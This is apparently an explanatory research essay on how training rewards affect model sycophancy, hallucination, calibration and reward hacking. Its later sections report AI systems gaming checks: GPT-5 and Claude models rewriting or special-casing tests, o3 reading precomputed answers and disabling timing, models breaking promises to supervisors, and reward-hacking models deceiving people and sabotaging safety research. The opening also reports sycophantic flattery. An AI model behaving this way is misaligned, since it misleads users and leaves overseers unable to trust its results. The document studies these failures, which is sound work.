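In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

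The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the users' response. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It later added sycophancy tests to the process and committed to blocking releases over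 behaviour problems. Its published specification already included an instruction not to be sycophantic, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025).

This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and the company changed too many things at once for anyone to know how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. But the case shows that the same preference can distort both training and testing, since users' approval helped produce the behaviour and then helped convince OpenAI that the model was ready. OpenAI also says that the new instructions on Sunday night removed much of the harm. Instructions can't restore lost knowledge, so much of the problem must have been in how the model responded to people.

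### Where sycophancy comes from in newer models

Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. The first test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user objected. The second measured how often it agreed with the user's stated opinion, where 50% would be neutral. The third measured social sycophancy, such as accepting the user's framing of a personal problem.

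| Test | Model | Pretrained | After supervised training | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
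| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. It lowered the score for two of the three models on the test most directly about truth. The biggest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo's agreement with opinions, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

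These results don't show that approval plays no part in sycophancy. Much of the supervised training data consisted of answers written by larger models, which had themselves been through preference training. A model that imitates those answers may pick up sycophancy without being trained on any ratings, and Yang and colleagues say they can't rule this out. In all three families, the answers favoured in the preference data also activated a "sycophancy direction" in the model more strongly than the rejected answers did. And a pretrained model that agrees with the user may only be predicting that a text will keep expressing the views it began with.

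Preference data leans toward agreement, but only slightly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one in three public datasets. The gap was 10.6 points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. It was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But on moral claims that the graders judged invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and −2.3 points in the dataset that sampled people from five countries. The lean toward agreement therefore depends heavily on who the raters are. Even a weak average preference can have a large effect if training optimizes strongly for it, as the calculations with biased raters showed.

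Measured rates of agreement with users depend heavily on the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that models behave differently when the user asks a question than when the user asserts something. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), Gemma 2 27B agreed with users' philosophical opinions 59.7% of the time and Qwen 3 32B did so 84% of the time. But Gemma also had a 93% bias toward whichever option came first. Since the experimenters showed every question with the options in both orders, this bias alone would pull Gemma's score toward 50%.

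Developers can reduce sycophancy without retraining. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models, so developers could leave the profile out when it isn't needed. Yang and colleagues pushed three models' activations away from the sycophancy direction while the models answered 20 questions based on mistaken beliefs. On a 100-point scale, OLMo's sycophancy fell from 27 to 16, and its answers stayed about as coherent. The other two models improved by 5 or 6 points, which could be chance with so few questions. The edit gave OLMo no new facts, so whatever it used to challenge those beliefs was already in the model.

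## Does reward for correct outcomes make accuracy pay?

Under outcome-based reinforcement learning, a program checks the model's answer to the windowpane question against a reference answer, "no". It gives a reward of 1 for "no" and 0 for "yes", so the reward no longer depends on the raters, seven in ten of whom believe the myth. Suppose that, as before, the model starts with a 40% chance of saying "yes" and β is 2. Training then multiplies the odds of "no" by e², or about 7.4, according to the formula for the optimum of penalised reward. This raises the probability of "no" from 60% to 92%, whereas training on the raters' preferences lowered it to 22%.

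People can still affect the reward, because someone had to write the reference answer. If that person believed the myth, the program would reward "yes" just as reliably. Some checks avoid this problem because the program can multiply two numbers itself, run a piece of code, or wait to see whether a predicted event happens. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reports that random errors in a checker mostly just slow learning, unless they are so common that passing no longer indicates that an answer is right.

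### Answers the model rarely gives

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. In practice, training can also fail to reinforce correct answers that are very unlikely. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. If a model gives the right answer 1% of the time, a group of eight samples has an 8% chance of including it. Otherwise all eight answers are wrong and get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them.

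Training of this kind can still make a lot of stored knowledge easier to retrieve. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer factual questions without reasoning first, and rewarded only correct answers. On one standard set of questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy rose from 30% to 46%, and two other models had similar gains. The test questions covered none of the facts in the training questions, so the models had presumably stored many of the tested facts already.

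The gains depended on how often the original model had produced the right answer. Among questions where its top answer was wrong, training corrected about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct answers in 128 samples, and 6% to 13% of those with none. A model can have some chance of giving the right answer even if no sample is correct, because an answer with a probability of 1 in 500 has a 77% chance of not appearing in 128 samples. But on a set of very obscure questions, where the models started with an accuracy of 4% to 5%, training made almost no difference. Rewarding correct answers can bring out a birthday that the model has stored, but it is too slow to be a practical way to teach the model a new one.

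Researchers disagree about whether something similar is true of reasoning. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that a base model given hundreds of attempts at each problem solves more problems than the same model after outcome training. Training can still help a lot in practice. If a solution has 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete it in 1.2% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete it in 67%. The second model can solve problems that were practically out of reach for the first, even though it does nothing new at any single step.

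The choice of training problems matters too. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) found that small models did better on hard equation problems after training on a mixture of problems than after training only on hard ones. This may be because the models rarely solved the hard problems at first and so had few successes to learn from.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and its best answer to a question has a 40% chance of being right. Its average reward is 0.4 if it answers and 0 if it says "I don't know". Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has an average reward of 1/365, which is still more than 0. So a right-or-wrong reward encourages a model to find the most probable answer, but not to report how probable it is.

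A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs c points and p is the probability of being right, the average reward for answering is

p − (1 − p)c

This is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50%, so the model should abstain when its best answer has a 40% chance of being right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

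Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why hallucinations persist through the later stages of training. They point out that if a grader gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing a hallucination.

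Kalai and colleagues doubt that another test for hallucination would help much. On all the other tests, a model that guesses would still outscore an equally knowledgeable model that abstains, and developers care about those scores. Letting models search the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a model still gains by guessing when its search fails.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding penalties for wrong answers to existing benchmarks and stating them in the instructions. For example, a model might be told to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points. If the instructions leave out the penalty, the model has to guess how cautious to be, and a model that suits one penalty will do badly under another. If they include it, answering whenever confidence is above the stated threshold is the best policy under every penalty. Some exams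 for people have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

This argument is about tests, which affect training only through developers' choices. It applies more directly to outcome-based reinforcement learning, where the score is the training objective.

### Fewer refusals and more confidence

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems. The prompts told the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but only correct answers earned a reward. They then tested the models on problems that had no answer, for example because necessary information was missing. On one set of word problems, a Qwen model's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. The other three models ended at 1% or less.

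The experimenters then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The same Qwen model now refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. It also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all the aliens are, although it had trained only on maths. Its accuracy on ordinary maths tests fell by between 0 and 7 percentage points. All the answerable test questions were mathematical, so it is unclear whether the model would also refuse factual questions it could answer.

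In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), outcome training on maths also raised the average confidence of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the model was very confident even when it was wrong. Training can also affect quite different tasks. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes work by Yin and colleagues in which training on school maths problems made models more likely to hallucinate software tools that weren't available to them.

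The evidence is mixed. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) reviews a comparison of 12 pairs of models. All four models that had supervised training on worked examples before reinforcement learning did better than their counterparts on two factual tests. The three that had only reinforcement learning did worse on one of the tests. But the models in each pair also differed in their data and rewards, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of outcome training.

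The large gains in factual recall that Yang and colleagues found are compatible with the collapse in refusals, because a model that stops abstaining can give both more right answers and more wrong ones. Yang and colleagues measured only how often models were right, so some of the gain may have come from extra guesses.

### A separate score for abstaining

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two rewards in *TruthRL*. Both gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. For abstaining, such as by answering "I don't know", the binary reward gave −1 and the ternary reward gave 0. The researchers trained models on one set of factual questions and tested them on that set and three others, with and without retrieved documents. The table shows the averages for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

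| Retrieved documents | Reward in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No | Binary | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| No | Ternary | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Yes | No training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Yes | Binary | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | Ternary | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Without documents, the binary reward increased both right and wrong answers, because the model stopped abstaining. The ternary reward cut wrong answers by more than half and right answers by only about one point.

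The ternary model also seems to have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. Without documents, the binary model answered an extra 48.5% of the questions, but was right on only an extra 5.7%. If both models could answer roughly the same questions correctly, about 12% of the answers the ternary model withheld would have been right, far below the 50% threshold for a penalty of 1. So the model had information about which questions it was likely to get wrong, but the binary reward did not encourage it to abstain on them.

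It did worse on a set of questions that required several steps of reasoning. Without documents, it got 8.2% of these right and 16.0% wrong, so it would have scored higher by refusing them all.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is a, a model should answer when 2p − 1 is greater than a, or equivalently when p is greater than (1 + a)/2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 give thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. On the set of questions used in training, with retrieved documents, the three models abstained 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of the time, and were wrong 26.9%, 19.4% and 15.8% of the time. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 works best, but their main measure is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is what the model with that reward was trained on. A hospital might reasonably prefer the model trained with a reward of 0.5, because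 it gave the fewest wrong answers.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), an answer that expresses uncertainty earns the same full reward as a correct one. The best policy under this reward is to abstain on every question. Training stopped short of that policy, with a useful result. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model abstained on 55% of the questions in one factual test, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%.

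### Rewards for calibrated confidence

When a model abstains, we learn only that its confidence was below some threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q along with each answer, and used the reward

R = C − (q − C)²

where C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

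p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The slope of the expected reward with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the best confidence to state is p. Setting q equal to p gives an expected reward of p − p(1 − p), which is p². This increases with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be correct. For an answer that is 40% likely to be correct, the expected reward is 0.16 if the model states 40% confidence and −0.2 if it states 100%.

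Both terms are necessary. With only the Brier term, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating zero confidence in it. The same strategy can still get the higher reward if log loss replaces the Brier score. The 40% answer would then have an expected reward of at most 0.4 − 0.673 = −0.273, while an absurd answer with zero confidence would get 0. The Brier score avoids this because its largest possible penalty is no bigger than the reward for a correct answer.

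Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, and they removed some of those paragraphs. They tested it on similar questions and on six other sets of questions, including maths and general knowledge.

| Reward | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
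|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong, plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward lowered calibration error on the trained task only because the model was right more often. The model was wrong 37% of the time on that task, with a calibration error of 0.37, and wrong 46% of the time on the other tasks, with a calibration error of 0.46. We would see these figures if it claimed to be 100% confident in every answer. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

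Adding the Brier score fixed most of this with little effect on accuracy. But an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large, and the model sometimes expressed high confidence in several answers that couldn't all be true. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) proposes training confidence as the relative probability of two reserved tokens instead of as a number the model writes. It reports better accuracy and calibration than earlier methods on maths and code.

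All these rewards train a model to estimate the chance that the checker will accept its answer. If the reference answer repeated the windowpane myth, the model would earn the most reward by giving the myth as its answer with high confidence.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is the clearest case of reward that tracks the truth, because events determine the correct answer. If a model says a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election, its reward depends on whether she wins. People's mistaken beliefs about the election don't affect the reward unless they affect the result.

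In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket and about 100,000 automatically generated questions. The model read news headlines published before the forecast date and gave a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score. It saw each question only once, in chronological order, because models that saw questions again learned what had happened. The test used 1,265 later questions. Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

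| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat o1, a leading model of the time that was probably much larger, but the market was clearly better than both.

The training algorithm GRPO normally divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, which can push a model toward overconfident forecasts. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model samples the forecasts 90% and 100%. If the event happens, the forecast of 100% scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, the forecast of 90% scores better by 0.19. On average 90% scores better, as it should under a proper scoring rule. But dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size. The forecast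 of 100% then gets the higher reward 90% of the time and the lower reward, by the same margin, only 10% of the time, so training pushes the model toward 100%.

Turtel and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence in practice. With the division, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. A training algorithm can therefore push a model towards exaggerated probabilities even when the reward in theory favours honest ones.

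Single outcomes also depend a lot on luck. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) had more success when it trained a model to match current market prices than when it used resolved outcomes, although the two experiments used different questions and information. Prices are less noisy, but they make the reward depend on human beliefs again. If the market is systematically wrong about something, the model earns the most reward by copying that mistake.

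Turtel and colleagues gave their model its headlines, so the reward didn't affect how it looked for evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model that searched the web, using only information from before each question's cutoff. On 265 questions, it had a Brier score of 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.256, a difference far too small to show which is better, but it cost only about 5% as much. If they calculated the score in the usual way, both models did slightly worse than a forecaster who always said 50%, so the questions must have been hard.

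AI systems did very well in Metaculus's 2026 forecasting contests. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot in summer 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot called laertes was leading the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, on 20 August. AFP reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places.

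It is hard to tell how much of this success came from training on resolved questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the typical AI forecaster as a frontier model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Some developers do train models on outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) mentions a 120-billion-parameter model that improved on a Metaculus benchmark after training with a Brier reward on about 10,000 resolved questions. But a bot's contest ranking also depends on its underlying model and its research program, and the rankings don't separate their effects from the effect of training on outcomes.

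### Right answers from wrong steps

Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct. A checker that scores only the final answer gives this trick the same reward as dividing both numbers by 16. The trick fails on most other fractions. For example, cancelling the twos in 12/24 gives 1/4, but the right answer is 1/2. Training on varied fractions would therefore favour the valid method, much as varied goals favour an accurate world model in the theorem about general agents.

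How much a reward on the final answer encourages a true step depends on how much that step affects the answer:

P(right answer | true step) − P(right answer | false step)

In a long multiplication, the difference is close to 1, because a wrong intermediate product almost always makes the result wrong. On a factual question it may be close to 0. A model could say that glass doesn't flow because it is a crystal, which is false, and still earn the full reward for answering "no" to the windowpane question. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model guesses the answer and then makes up a plausible justification for it.

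Wrong steps are common even in maths solutions that reach the right answer. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions with the right final answer, and 49.9% were correct in solutions with the wrong one. A reward based only on the final answer would have given correct and wrong steps in the same solution the same reward or penalty.

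Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied what happens to false statements in a model's reasoning when training rewards correct answers. A model asked for the world's highest mountain might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself, and give the right answer. The reward then makes everything the model wrote more likely, including the sentence about Arizona. In the six models they trained, 27% to 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained a false claim.

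Researchers collected false claims from reasoning that had led to right answers and turned each one into a multiple-choice question. Models chose a claim more often after the training step that rewarded it, by an average of 4.83 percentage points. The increase was only 0.17 points for false claims that the models had made on questions outside the training set. Whether the model had retracted the claim made almost no difference. Models also became less likely to abstain on questions about the rewarded claims, by an average of 7.23%.

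The effect is small, and a model that picks a false claim from a list might never state it unprompted. But the claims also became more probable as free text, and the comparison with unrewarded claims makes it likely that the reward was responsible. So outcome training can make a model's beliefs about the world slightly less accurate while improving its answers.

Rewarding correct outcomes can also make a model's answers less faithful to the evidence. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a medical model trained only on outcomes raised its correctness score by 0.60, but its factual support score fell by 0.43. The model retrieved evidence but didn't use it, and answered from what it had memorised instead. A combined measure of these two scores and three others still rose, which would have hidden the problem. When the reward also covered faithfulness to the evidence, both kinds of reward rose together.

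Developers can also reward the intermediate steps directly, an approach called process reward. If r_t is the score for step t, the total reward is Σ r_t instead of a single score for the answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says process rewards give a model more detailed feedback but are harder to collect, and easier to exploit if designers specify them badly. In most subjects, a person or another model also has to judge whether each step is true, which introduces many of the same problems as using raters.

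### Formal proofs

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof. The model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. The kernel would reject a proof that 16/64 equals 1/4 by cancelling the sixes, because no theorem allows that step, even though the conclusion is true. A model rewarded only for proofs the kernel accepts therefore gets no reward for reaching a true conclusion through an invalid step.

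The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. If someone translates a conjecture into Lean and accidentally leaves out a condition, a model can earn the reward by proving a different and perhaps trivial theorem. The kernel also checks only the finished proof. Models usually reason in ordinary language before writing it, and false statements in that reasoning don't reduce the reward if the proof succeeds.

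## What does a model need to know to cheat a reward?

Suppose a programmer writes the checker for the windowpane question so that it accepts any answer containing the word "no". The answer "yes and no" then earns the full reward. A model that chose this answer because of the flaw would need accurate information about the checker, but none about glass. It would answer differently if the programmer fixed the flaw, but it would give the same answer if glass did flow.

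A model could also arrive at "yes and no" by luck. If it already tended to hedge this way, training would reinforce the habit each time the answer passed, even if the model represented nothing about the checker. A model that did represent the checker would get the same reward for the same answer, so we can't tell from the reward alone which kind we have.

### When knowing the checker pays

As an invented example, suppose an honest attempt at a task passes 70% of the time, and the training method deducts 0.10 for the effort, so the average reward is 0.60. A shortcut involves a deduction of only 0.02, always passes if the check has a certain flaw, and otherwise always fails. If a fraction f of the checks have the flaw, the average rewards are

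always honest: 0.60; always the shortcut: f − 0.02; the shortcut only where it works: 0.98f + 0.60(1 − f)

| Checks with the flaw | Always honest | Always the shortcut | Shortcut only where it works | Gain from recognising the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.676 | 0.076 |
| 62% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.836 | 0.236 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.942 | 0.062 |
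| 100% | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |

The last column is the advantage over the better of the two fixed policies. It is zero when every check has the flaw, because always taking the shortcut then does just as well. Training rewards a model for representing whether a check has the flaw only if some checks have it and others don't, for the same reason that varied tasks reward a frog for distinguishing more kinds of pool.

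Flawed checks also make knowledge of the task less useful. Suppose a better understanding of the tasks would raise the honest pass rate from 70% to 80%. The improvement would add 0.10 to the average reward of a model that always works honestly, but only 0.01 to that of a model that takes the shortcut on 90% of tasks.

More capable models are better at finding flaws, but also better at solving tasks honestly, so it isn't obvious whether they should cheat more than less capable ones. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) finds mixed evidence. Two comparisons found more cheating by more capable models, each with one developer's models as an exception, and a third found less. The paper also describes a benchmark on which models that didn't cheat on the standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. We would expect this from the calculation, since a harder task lowers the honest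 pass rate and may leave the flaw as easy to exploit as before.

### Habits that happen to score well

Some reward hacking requires no knowledge of the reward. In 2026, several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's explanation, which Rogero summarises, is that a reward model it had built to encourage a "nerdy" personality happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Training made these answers more common, and OpenAI then used some of them to train new models. A model could acquire this habit without any information about why goblins scored well.

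The same is true of older systems, such as a simulated boat that circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing its race. The boat's controller had no concept of a race, so it couldn't have represented the difference between what its designers wanted and what they measured.

We can test whether a model cheats out of habit or because it knows how the check works by changing the check and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes too. If the change removes the flaw, a habit should persist for a while, whereas a model that represents the check should stop using the shortcut or look for another. A better test changes only what the model believes about the check, so that the model can't just be reacting to failed attempts. We can also look at whether the model seeks out information about the check, and whether editing its internal representation of the check changes what it does.

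### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) consists of programming tasks that no honest solution can pass. It takes short programming problems from LiveCodeBench and repairs to real software from SWE-bench, then uses a language model to alter the unit tests so that they contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects the wrong result, such as that 7 is not prime. In the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different results from the same input. The prompt told models to follow the written instructions and to stop if the tests were flawed, so any pass implies cheating.

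GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

The models cheated in ways that required different amounts of knowledge. To write a program that returns "not prime" only for the number 7, a model must know which number the test uses and the expected result. To redefine "equals" so that every comparison succeeds, it must know how the test compares results, but not the expected result. Rewriting the test requires almost no knowledge. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder rewrote the test in over 79% of their cheating on the conflicting tasks, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

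When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero. This was nearly inevitable, because a model can't guess that a hidden test requires 7 to be classified as not prime. The result confirms that these hacks depend on information about the check, but a model might still have tried to cheat and failed. Letting models read the tests but not change them prevented the cruder method of editing the tests and left the other methods available.

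On the short problems, the models' cheating rates depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks under the loosest prompt and 1% under the strictest, and o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt gave models the impossible instruction to both follow the specification and pass all the tests, so some of that cheating may have been an attempt to obey. But the rates were nearly as high under a prompt that didn't tell models to pass the tests. On the SWE-bench tasks, a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate only from 54% to 66%.

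Models also cheated less when they had an acceptable way to give up. Zhong and colleagues let them end a task by flagging it for human attention, which reduced cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. This option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. GPT-5 and o3 could evidently recognise many of the impossible tasks, but they rarely acted on this until they had a simple way to report it.

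### Whether o3 knew it was cheating

The best-known examples come from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. In one task, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a very fast program for a graphics processor. o3's program found the correct answer the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and disabled a step the system needed to measure time properly. Doing all this would be hard without fairly detailed knowledge of the scoring system.

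An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on METR's main set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on a set of AI research tasks, where the model could read the whole scoring function. This fits the idea that cheating requires information about the scorer. However, METR notes that the research tasks may also have been harder, and that o3 used different tools on them.

METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics task matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted. So its answer varied by task, and at least sometimes o3 could tell that its behaviour was unwanted. But METR asked after o3 had produced its plan, and a model might judge a plan correctly when asked without having used that judgement to form it.

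Asking o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several prompts. The model planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when told to use only methods that the designer likely intended. With 20 runs each, these differences could be chance. METR's added instructions only restricted what o3 could do, whereas the strictest prompt in *ImpossibleBench* also gave the model something else to do. That may be why the *ImpossibleBench* prompt worked much better, though the tasks and most of the models also differed.

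In another task, o3 often assumed that the answers to a programming contest were available and wrote code to read them, but there were no answers to read. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a behaviour that training had instilled. It seems closer to a blind habit, or at least to a false belief about the environment. Even so, looking for answers can be worthwhile for a model that doesn't know whether they exist. If a search carries a penalty of 0.02 and success raises the expected reward from 0.60 to 1 before the penalty, searching is worthwhile whenever the chance of finding the answers is above 5%.

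The models received no reward for their scores in METR's tests, so their behaviour there is only indirect evidence of what earned reward during training.

### Changing beliefs about the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, directly tested whether beliefs about the grader affect a model's behaviour. The researchers trained two copies of a model to predict thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so neither copy could simply imitate behaviour it had read about.

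The experimenters used versions of o3 from early and late in a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. They gave each a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
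| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. A habit that didn't depend on this belief would have produced similar rates in both copies.

The documents need to contrast what the grader rewards with what someone else wants. If they had described only the grader, a model might have concluded that users and developers want the same thing, and changed its behaviour to please them. Højmark and colleagues saw this in early trials. They also tested the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the user or the company's leadership, and it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

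The results were similar for harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. During o3's training, its choices increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences when these conflicted with someone else's. Its choices changed comparatively little when two other parties, such as users and the company, disagreed. In a separate experiment, training another model to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

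The differences between the rates are more informative than the absolute rates, because both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often than before, probably by mentioning honesty so much. The beliefs were also false, so the experiment shows that the models used their information about the grader, but not that their usual information is accurate.

Højmark and colleagues describe findings from Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Probes showed that Claude Fable 5's internal representations distinguished training environments that were easier to exploit from those that were harder, and the distinction grew during training. When Anthropic pushed the model's activations away from its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

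This resembles the Othello experiments, in which editing the model's internal representation of the board changed the moves it predicted. The model here had apparently built a representation of its grader and was using it to earn more reward. But an edit can also lower reward by making the model worse in general, so it would be useful to know whether edits of the same size in other directions lowered reward less.

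### Wider effects of learning to cheat

Learning to cheat on some tasks in training may also change how a model behaves on other tasks. Anthropic studied this in *From Shortcuts to Sabotage* (November 2025), using environments from its production training. In Rogero's summary, models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people and to sabotage safety research. RLHF then removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

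One remedy was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. If the same cheating does less harm when a model has permission, then the harm must depend partly on what the model has learned about its developers' wishes. A plausible explanation is that only a model that cheats without permission learns to act against those wishes, but Rogero notes that the method has gaps and that nobody understands well why it works.

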